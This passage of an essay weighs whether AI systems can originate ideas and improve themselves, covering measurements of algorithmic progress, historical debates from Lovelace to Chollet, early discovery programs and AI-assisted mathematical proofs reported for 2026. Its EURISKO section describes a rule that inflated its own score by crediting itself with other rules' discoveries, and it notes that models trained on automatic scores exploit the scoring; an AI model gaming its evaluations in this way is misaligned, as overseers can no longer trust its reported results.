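These histories don't show how much each advance contributed. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), compared published models and estimated that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the transformer accounting for a factor of 7. Efficiency gains multiply, so the transformer's share of the total is calculated with logarithms, as log 7 / log 22,000, or about 20%. The paper adds that this share could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more computing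 power.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced its parts with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer parts reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 2. Moving from an LSTM to a transformer with all the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces, the total was about 76, far below 22,000.

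They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The saving grows in this way when the removable part of the error falls faster with computing power, *C*, for the new method than for the old one. If it falls as *C*⁻ᵐ for the old method and *C*⁻ⁿ for the new one, the saving grows as *C* to the power 1 − *m*/*n*. With *m* at 0.07 and *n* at 0.10, for example, a thousandfold increase in computing power makes the saving about eight times larger.

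Extending the measured curves to the training budgets of 2023 gave the following estimates:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, and most of that gain exists only at large scale. Ho's estimate is 6.5 times as large as the total gain.

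The weak point is the extrapolation, because the largest LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ operations, while the estimates are for about 10²². In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho himself calls an extrapolation this long heroic. He also points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training computing power, which better data explains more easily. The comparison may also overstate the transformer's advantage, because researchers spent years learning to tune transformers at scale and never did the same for LSTMs. The study doesn't cover reinforcement learning, although Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining.

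If they are even roughly right, measured algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the number of new ideas. In their example, a laboratory trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts transformers without inventing anything new. Its methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a related calculation for a fixed and fairly small budget. It finds that efficiency doubles about every 13 months, instead of the 8 that Ho and colleagues found, and that almost all of the remaining progress comes from the switch to the transformer.

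Scale also affects which ideas people notice. In the experiments of *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), techniques meant for large models made small ones worse. A researcher who tested them only on small models would have dropped them. But according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), half of the innovations in its catalogue would have been possible with no more computing power than it took to train GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work better at large scale because they knew more computers were coming and looked for such methods.

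### What the 700-fold figure measures

The 700-fold fall in training time since 2019 covers a different period, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. It measures the time needed, on the same hardware, to reach GPT-2's error at predicting text. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, traces a figure of 707 to an analysis by Parker Whitfill. That figure includes gains from methods that make a chip perform more operations per second, such as storing numbers less precisely. The number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years.

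A similar-looking figure measures cost in dollars. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who matched GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original. Part of that 600-fold fall came from cheaper hardware. Byrnes roughly estimates a factor of 6 from hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software tuned to the machine.

GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, so neither figure includes gains that appear only in large models. The figures also don't measure reasoning. They mostly reflect improvements people made to an existing design.

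### Clark's argument from Lego

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this kind of improvement makes up most of AI research. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), he asked whether the field is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. He accepts that people occasionally have an idea that changes the whole field, such as the transformer or mixtures of experts. Mostly, though, they take a working system, enlarge part of it, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it up again. Many other experiments repeat earlier ones with different settings, which a program can choose.

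Agents are already good at much of this work. Clark therefore concludes that even if AI systems are fairly uncreative, "it feels safe to bet they can push themselves forward", though more slowly than if they had original insights. He disputes premise 4 of the objection, because he thinks AI can improve itself a great deal without deep new ideas. He hardly disputes premise 3, that faster testing does not supply new ideas.

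Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028. He put the chance at only 30% for 2027 because he thinks research takes some creativity that AI had not yet clearly shown. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he expects human invention will be needed. Clark's company sells these systems. He relies on public results, but his description of how the field advances is an insider's impression rather than a count.

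Since May 2024, programmers have competed to train a small model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible on eight chips. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. A METR researcher, with help from Claude, sorted the records by how original they were. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as installing a newer software library or changing a schedule, made training 21 times faster. Deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One of these was Muon, a new way of adjusting the weights, which developers later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

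Small improvements have also continued. For a later analysis, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work. The effort per record seems to have stayed fairly stable, which surprised METR because easy improvements should run out first.

Work on data also fits Clark's picture. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models on every pairing of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering web pages, which a laboratory can test directly. Patel and his co-author still warn against dismissing work on model design, because they think its main contribution was to stop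 larger training runs from breaking down. That work matches Clark's loop almost exactly. The results may not carry over to large models, which have room to absorb poorer text.

### The bitter lesson

A well-known precursor to Clark's argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Sutton (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI, Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own understanding of chess, speech or vision into their programs. This helped for a while, until simpler methods that used search or learning overtook these programs on faster computers. Sutton wanted researchers to build in only methods that let a machine make discoveries for itself, not what people had already discovered.

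The essay came out a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and many people have since taken the success of large language models as proof that it was right. *Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article, describes a review of twenty years of computer-vision papers, which found that they strongly adhered to the lesson's principles. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that the lesson keeps proving right but asks for what range of problems it holds.

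Sutton himself called language models a dead end in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), arguing that they cannot learn on the job. He also objected that they depend on human-made text, which is limited. Patel replied in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that learning by imitation complements learning from experience.

Sutton's "bitter lesson" counts against the view that human insight into a problem is irreplaceable, but it leaves open where general methods come from. People invented attention and reinforcement learning, and Sutton thinks the field needs another invention like them.

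### Rare ideas or small steps?

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, would probably agree with Sutton about that. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and he expects another age of research from 2026. Gundlach reaches a similar conclusion in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* and calls his position a "great-algorithms view". If two changes produced 88% of the gain, a system that only scales and repairs existing methods would miss most of it.

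METR's figures seem to conflict with this, since shallow and moderate ideas produced about 89% of the speedup, measured on the same logarithmic scale. The two results are compatible because Gundlach and colleagues start from the LSTM, so their measurement includes the switch to the transformer, while the competitors already had a transformer when they started. Small steps produce most of the progress within a design, but a change of design can contribute more than all of them combined.

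Still, the size of a gain doesn't show how creative the idea was. Chinchilla's correction was valuable, and finding it took a big budget and a careful sweep of settings, which is the sort of work agents do well. The transformer is a better example of a rare idea, but its gain was modest at small scale and became enormous only because companies kept buying computers.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate implies that if the field had had nothing better than LSTMs, its models in 2023 would have been about as good as the transformers that 2019 budgets could buy. Training budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate the estimated factor of 352 takes a little over four years. That delay is serious and would have kept growing, but it is closer to Clark's slower progress than to a standstill, as long as somebody keeps paying for the computers.

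Clark's argument is weakest on where the small steps come from. Techniques that competitors imported directly from papers and software libraries made GPT-2 training 6.7 times faster, and adaptations of existing work contributed a further factor of 3.0. Ideas invented during the competition contributed a factor of only 1.6. But people elsewhere had developed the imported techniques, and over time there were fewer left to import. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. A system that could only apply known techniques would have done very well at first and then found less and less to apply. Most of the later inventions were small, so making them would not have required anything like Einstein's ability.

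An AI system could also have made a lot of progress by retrying old ideas. Convolutional networks, mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning were all published at least twenty years before they became successful, and in each case much more computing power had become available by then. An agent that retested the old literature after every tenfold increase in computing power might have found all three without having any new ideas of its own. This is easier to say in hindsight, because the literature also contains thousands of ideas that still don't work at any scale anyone has tried. Testing them all on large models would be too expensive, so the agent would need enough research taste to pick a short list.

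## Can a machine originate an idea at all?

An agent that retests old papers still depends on the people who wrote them for its ideas. If machines could never do more than this, recursive self-improvement would be impossible, however good the models became. A century before the first electronic computers, people were already arguing about whether a machine could originate an idea.

### Lovelace and Turing

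In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She also expected it to help mathematics indirectly, because people would have to rearrange their formulas to suit the engine and would understand them better as a result.

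Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced the Turing test. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines Lovelace knew gave her no reason to think a machine could learn. But the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate ideas, the Analytical Engine could too. It is far from certain that any can, and the speed required might be more than anyone could ever build, but the argument means that Lovelace had not found a limit on machines in general.

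Other critics said that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known principles. A standard of originality strict enough to exclude every machine would probably also exclude Einstein, who took his geometry from Riemann and started from an old observation about falling bodies.

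Turing also reported that machines often surprised him. This proves little, because dice are surprising too. His better point was that people expect no surprises from a machine because they wrongly assume that whoever knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess are easy to learn and determine which opening moves are best, but nobody knows which moves those are. Working out the consequences of rules can produce knowledge that the people who wrote them lacked.

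Turing did not want to give machines credit too easily. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes his view that it would be cheating to arrange a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form intended in advance, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". Near the end of the 1950 paper, he compared minds to atomic piles, much as Yudkowsky did later. He wrote that most minds are below the critical size, so they produce on average less than one idea in response to each idea they are given, but a few produce a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could.

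Another argument comes from mathematical logic. Turing had proved that every digital computer must fail on some yes-or-no questions about what other computers will do. Some people concluded that human minds are superior, but he replied that nobody had shown people to be free of similar limits. Besides, a research laboratory only has to find some methods that work better than its present ones, which doesn't require infallible answers to every such question.

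*Human Creativity and AI* (2025) points out that a modern follower of Lovelace can accept that a machine's output is creative and still credit whoever built the machine. That may be the right way to assign credit, but it makes no difference to recursive self-improvement, because a better training method speeds up development of the next model regardless of who gets the credit.

### Wiener and Samuel

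By 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that played checkers by scoring each position on a number of features, such as which side had more pieces, and adding up the scores with a weight for each feature. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that the program learned to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of playing time. He had given it the rules, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but had not told it how much each feature mattered or even whether it was good or bad.

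The mathematician Norbert Wiener took such programs as proof that Lovelace's view was wrong. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". A learning program reviewed its past games and adopted the weights that best matched winning play. Its opponents saw originality in its tactics and even its strategy. Wiener found this alarming, because people might understand what a fast machine was doing only after it was too late to stop it.

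Samuel disagreed in the same journal four months later. "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in," he wrote, as quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, according to extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. In draft comments, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later worries as "an almost paranoid obsession", although he expected computers to take over many tasks that only people could do at the time.

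Samuel, who had lost to his own program, insisted that nothing new had come out of it. He was right that his code and the games it played determined every move, but he had supplied a procedure for finding the weights, not the weights themselves. If he had known them, he could have typed them in. Samuel also wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Even if he was right about will, self-improvement requires designs that the designers did not already know, and Wiener's argument holds for that purpose.

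The program could pick features from Samuel's list, but he knew of no satisfactory way to have it invent new ones. Experienced players noticed that it lacked any sustained strategy or "deep objective", according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, and in 1965 the world champion beat it in all four games they played by mail. People also made claims of machine originality freely at the time. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, mentions that the Perceptron of 1958, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks, was advertised as the first machine capable of original ideas.

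### Having ideas and checking them

The objection relies on a clear distinction between having an idea and testing it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called the two the context of discovery and the context of justification in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He left the question of how a chemist came to think of a structure to psychology, and treated whether the evidence supports it as a matter of logic. The standard example is August Kekulé, who said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth, though the dream is not evidence for or against that structure.

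Karl Popper had made a similar distinction in 1934. He denied that there is any logical method for having new ideas, and thought that every discovery contains something irrational. This doesn't mean that a machine, which follows rules, cannot make discoveries, because if no method leads reliably to good ideas, people don't have one either. A guess from a random number generator is as admissible in science as one from a dream, because scientists criticise guesses after they have been made.

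The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in 1960 and argued that discovery itself consists of trial and selection. His account, *blind variation and selective retention*, has three parts: something that produces variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way to keep and reproduce the ones selected. Evolution does this with mutation, survival and heredity. A thinker does it by testing possibilities against a remembered picture of the world, which is quicker and safer than testing them in the world. Campbell called the variation "blind" because the thinker cannot know beforehand which variation will succeed, not because it is random. He cited Poincaré, who described a sleepless night when ideas crowded in and collided until pairs of them locked together.

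The AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had stressed that good problem solvers don't try things blindly, because they have rules of thumb that exclude most of the options. Campbell answered that a rule of thumb is knowledge left over from earlier trials, and that people still have to guess beyond that knowledge. If he was right, researchers acquire research taste from experiments, and an AI could acquire it in the same way.

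This account is hard to refute, because almost any train of thought can be described as variation followed by selection, but it fits ordinary research quite well. The researcher who suspected near-identical web pages had probably tested and rejected several other explanations in her head before she reached the one she would call her idea. If discovery consists entirely of generating and testing ideas, premise 3 (faster testing does not supply new ideas) is at best a claim about how good the generator is.

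### How much insight can speed replace?

Suppose a new training method involves 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to remove near-copies from the data. There are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A laboratory that tests 10,000 a day would test them all in about 105 days and find the best one without anyone knowing why it is the best. With 40 choices, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the same laboratory would need about 300,000 years. Even if it worked a thousand times faster, it would still need about 300 years.

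If an experienced researcher correctly settles 20 of the 40 choices by judgement, the search again takes 105 days. Each correct choice halves the work, so her 20 judgements shorten the search as much as a millionfold increase in speed would.

But she has to get all 20 choices right. If she has a 90% chance of being right on each, independently of the others, the chance of this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per choice, it is about 82%. She could allow for one mistake by also searching every case in which exactly one of her choices is reversed, but the search would then take 21 times as long, or about six years.

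Exhaustive testing can therefore replace insight only in small spaces. But it is necessary only when the score of one combination gives no information about any other. If each choice helps or hurts regardless of the rest, the laboratory can test all 40 by changing one at a time, which takes only 41 tests. Simon's example was a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average if nothing showed which dials were right, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting.

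Many improvements in AI research can be found one at a time. In the contest to train a GPT-2-level model faster, for example, programmers could keep one improvement and look for the next. Judgement matters much more when improvements work only in combination, or only at a scale too expensive to test often.

Reasoning can also shrink a search. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their programs examined only about 10¹⁴ positions, because the logic of the game made the rest irrelevant to the proof.

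### Ideas that are not on the list

Many people would say that the example leaves out the important part, since somebody had to write down the 40 choices. Bosch's team could have tested metals for the reactor wall indefinitely without arriving at a two-part wall, because a two-part wall is not a metal. No physicist in 1905 had a list of possible theories of gravity that included curved space. On this view, a real discovery changes what counts as a candidate, which a search through a fixed set can never do.

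The usual reply is to search for the set as well. Wiener described successive levels of this kind in chess, from tactics to strategy, then to the considerations that should decide the strategy, then to how much of the past record is still relevant. He saw no particular level at which machines would have to stop, though he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time. Alternatively, the set can be broad from the start. Any training method a laboratory can run is a computer program, so a system that writes programs could write any of them, including those no person would have listed.

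This answers the objection in principle, but the search would take an enormous amount of computation. Forty yes-or-no choices are 40 bits, or about five typed characters, and useful programs are much longer. A new framing is also harder to judge than a new setting. Einstein's draft theory of 1913 got Mercury's orbit wrong, and a strict automatic check might have rejected the whole approach two years before it worked. The remaining objection is that machines lack the judgement to search such a space in a reasonable time. Only testing can show whether that is true of a given machine.

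### AM, EURISKO and BACON

Some early AI researchers took literally the idea that discovery is search and built programs that searched for discoveries. Douglas Lenat finished AM, short for Automated Mathematician, at Stanford in 1976. It started with about 115 basic concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for proposing new concepts and rating how interesting they were. One rule was to look at the extreme cases of any interesting operation. Applying this rule to the operation of listing a number's divisors led AM to numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

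AM went on to conjecture that every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). Mathematicians had known both for centuries, but Lenat had not given the program the concept of a number. AM's output then deteriorated, because its rules of thumb about sets gave poor guidance in number theory and it could not write new ones.

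Lenat and John Seely Brown later suggested another reason. AM created concepts by making small changes to short programs in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that many of these changes produced meaningful concepts. Fewer did as the definitions got longer. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained that the published account did not match the code and that some discoveries seemed to depend on rules written to produce them. It is still unclear how much the search contributed to the discoveries.

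Lenat designed EURISKO, the program whose gains petered out in Yudkowsky's account, to fix AM's main defect by letting the new program revise its own rules of thumb. In 1981 EURISKO won a national tournament of a space-battle game with a fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships, which experienced players thought ridiculous. It won again the next year under changed rules. But Lenat had reviewed the results every morning and steered the program, and he credited himself with 60% of the victory.

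EURISKO also rated its rules by the discoveries they had contributed to. One rule rose almost to the top by adding its own name to the credits of other rules' discoveries. The program had no trouble producing variations, but it judged them badly. A program that can edit its own standards can easily spoil them. Lenat decided that such programs needed far more knowledge of the world, and he spent the following decades entering common-sense facts into a database called Cyc.

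BACON, which Pat Langley, Simon and others developed from the late 1970s, searched for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. When a result stayed constant, it recorded the result as a law. The table shows how these rules lead to Kepler's third law of planetary motion. *D* is each planet's distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's, and *P* is its orbital period in years.

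| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON takes their ratio, *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies the two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant.

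Kepler took years to find his third law, but most of his work was deciding what to compare and getting reliable numbers from observations of the sky. Yulin Qin and Simon later gave 14 students the two columns of numbers without saying what they meant, and four of the students found the law. BACON had automated a step that an ordinary student can sometimes do in an hour. Later versions could introduce quantities that were not in the data. For example, given the currents that different wires carried, BACON could assign each wire a number that works like its electrical resistance, but its designers had decided what form a new quantity could take.

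All three programs used up what their creators had supplied and then had little left to work with. A language model starts with most of published science and can write new rules in English or code, so it does not have the shortage of knowledge that Lenat blamed. EURISKO's other problem remains, because models trained on automatic scores often learn to exploit the scoring.

### Chollet's argument about environments

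In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a well-known argument against an intelligence explosion that does not depend on machines being uncreative. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), on the institute's website.

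Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A clever person who grows up alone in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". In his view, most human problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, so improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He expected civilisation to build superhuman AI, but argued that this AI could not build a better one by itself, for the same reason that no individual could have built it alone. Chollet added that minds and tools have been improving each other for a long time, and that bottlenecks have kept scientific progress roughly linear.

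*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from *techne*, a more general ability to solve problems with the help of technology. Human intelligence has not changed much, so better brains cannot explain why people can now fly to the Moon.

Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only some of those problems, and they have patterns. For a coin with an unknown bias, a rule that goes back to Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A rule that always predicts a 73% chance of heads is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule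 soon does almost as well on that coin, and it also works on coins with any other bias. A person is more general still, and can notice when heads and tails are alternating. None of these methods works on sequences without any pattern, but they don't have to in order to be useful.

His main reply was that Chollet had shown only that a mind needs some experience of its environment, and that a little could be enough. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, started with the rules of Go and no human games, and overtook all human players after three days of playing against itself. The example is weak support because Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate the whole environment perfectly and quickly, and always knows who won. AlphaGo Zero improved quickly because its environment was fast, which is close to what Chollet would have predicted.

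Yudkowsky is more convincing when he compares one mind with a civilisation. Computers have overtaken human players at chess and Go, so a single system can get much further on a problem than humanity as a whole. Adding people also helps less than one might expect. Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. A laboratory can also run many copies of a model, so an AI research effort may be better compared to an institution than to a single person.

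In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had advanced at a steady rate, but he blamed bureaucracy and the limits of human brains, which an AI might not share. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, who had computers but could run no new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might then speed up by only 50 times, because the researchers would have to wait for their computers.

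Chollet's argument works against an isolated mind that grows smarter by thinking about itself, which no company is trying to build. AI companies' agents have the scientific literature, programming tools and thousands of chips, the kinds of external aids Chollet considered decisive.

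## Has AI discovered things that people had not thought of?

Until 2026, the usual example of an original idea from a machine was a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experienced players would hardly ever have played in that position, and some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned from human games before it practised against itself, and it estimated that a person would choose that move about once in 10,000 times. The stone turned out to be well placed, and AlphaGo won the game.

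To judge a case like this, it helps to ask who chose the problem, who supplied the key idea, and who or what checked the result. People invented Go and decided that a program should win at it, the program came up with the move, and the rules of the game determined who won.

In his May 2026 essay, Clark wrote that no machine had produced a more impressive flash of insight in the past ten years, which he counted as weak evidence against AI creativity. His remark was out of date within months, at least for mathematics.

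### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, some famous and some that hardly anyone has worked on. Early in 2026, a team of mathematicians used a system built on Google's Gemini model to try to solve about 700 of them. According to Clark, the team found 13 solutions and thought one was mildly interesting. In its paper, the team counts only five of the 13 as apparently new. The other eight were already in the literature, but nobody had linked them to Erdős's problems.

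Erdős chose the problems, the model supplied at most five new arguments, and mathematicians had to read the output to find out which parts were right. A success rate below 1% on mostly neglected problems is consistent with AI being a fast but mediocre tester. It is also consistent with the view of Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, who wrote in September 2025 that AI could help an expert "get unstuck" but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025).

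In 2016 Aaronson asked how many copies of a quantum state are needed to estimate many of its properties at once. By August 2026 he was reporting, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, that four researchers had come much closer to the answer and credited ChatGPT with the main ideas. This reverses the division of labour in the objection, because the AI had the ideas and people wrote them up.

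### VP ≠ VNP

The most important result in theoretical computer science that year was about two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, both formulas multiply numbers chosen so that each row and column is used exactly once, then add up the products from every possible choice, but the determinant gives half the products a minus sign. A 30-by-30 table has about 2.7 × 10³² such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant with roughly 9,000 multiplications, while the best known method for the permanent needs more than ten billion.

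In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows, *n*. This conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of the better-known P ≠ NP.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems. One solution showed that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table takes at least on the order of *n*² log log *n* operations. This is barely more than *n*², the number of entries in the table, but Aaronson found it the most exciting of the ten. Two commenters on his blog disagreed. One wrote that the proof just applied a method that Walter Baur and Volker Strassen had published in the 1980s, which any specialist would have tried first. The other thought that getting known techniques to work on the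 permanent was "non-trivial" but no breakthrough. The same argument worked for formulas that are easy to compute, so it was unlikely to lead to VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson asked why, if it was so simple, the bound for such a famous problem had been stuck for decades.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both also supplied versions that a computer can check. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

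The August criticism helps show why the November proofs must contain a step that distinguishes the permanent from easy formulas: an argument that treats them alike cannot prove that the permanent is hard. Specialists had failed to find such a step for more than 40 years, though it could still be a new use of known mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion, and a formula known since the nineteenth century overestimates this by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula's error always stays small, for example no more than about 1.1 million at a trillion. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros (the points where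 it equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones) on a single line.

AI first made progress related to the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. In Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, Claude describes a coordinating agent that launched other agents about sixty times and started over at one point. The agents failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function. The paper names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument, while Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation". His guidance is very unlikely to have included the key mathematical idea.

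Anthropic calls the theorem an unintended by-product of Sumner's request, so nobody had chosen that exact problem. The company also says the theorem extends the reach of mathematicians' ideas, a more modest claim than calling it original. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* pointed out that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version of it, made with Claude. In a note quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he explains in unusual detail who did what. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the matching setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

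The step that Alpöge singles out goes back to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a simple way to prove an easier, related hypothesis. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 600 has at most 600 zeros, counting repeats, so if the zero at each solution is repeated 20 times, there can be at most 30 solutions. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

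Alpöge and Claude considered a substitute, a chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift is a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain would replace one repeat. Claude suggested that a sum over the primes up to *X* needed a chain of length √*X*, or a thousand lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

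Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, but he also had a reason to keep more of the credit for himself. If his account is right, a human expert chose the approach and the model supplied several of the decisive ideas. Mowshowitz adds that Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so Claude built on a result from another company's AI within about six weeks.

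### How anyone knows that the proof is right

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code instead of a readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code is for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes Lean, introduced in 2013, as a way to avoid the repeated checking by hand that mathematicians have always had to do. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

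A Lean proof can still mislead if it proves something other than the theorem in its title. The groups that maintain Lean and its main library therefore compared the proved statement with the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work on his university's servers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

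None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein also drafted a readable account with help from three AI systems. At 265 pages, the draft still relied on thirteen intermediate statements it did not prove.

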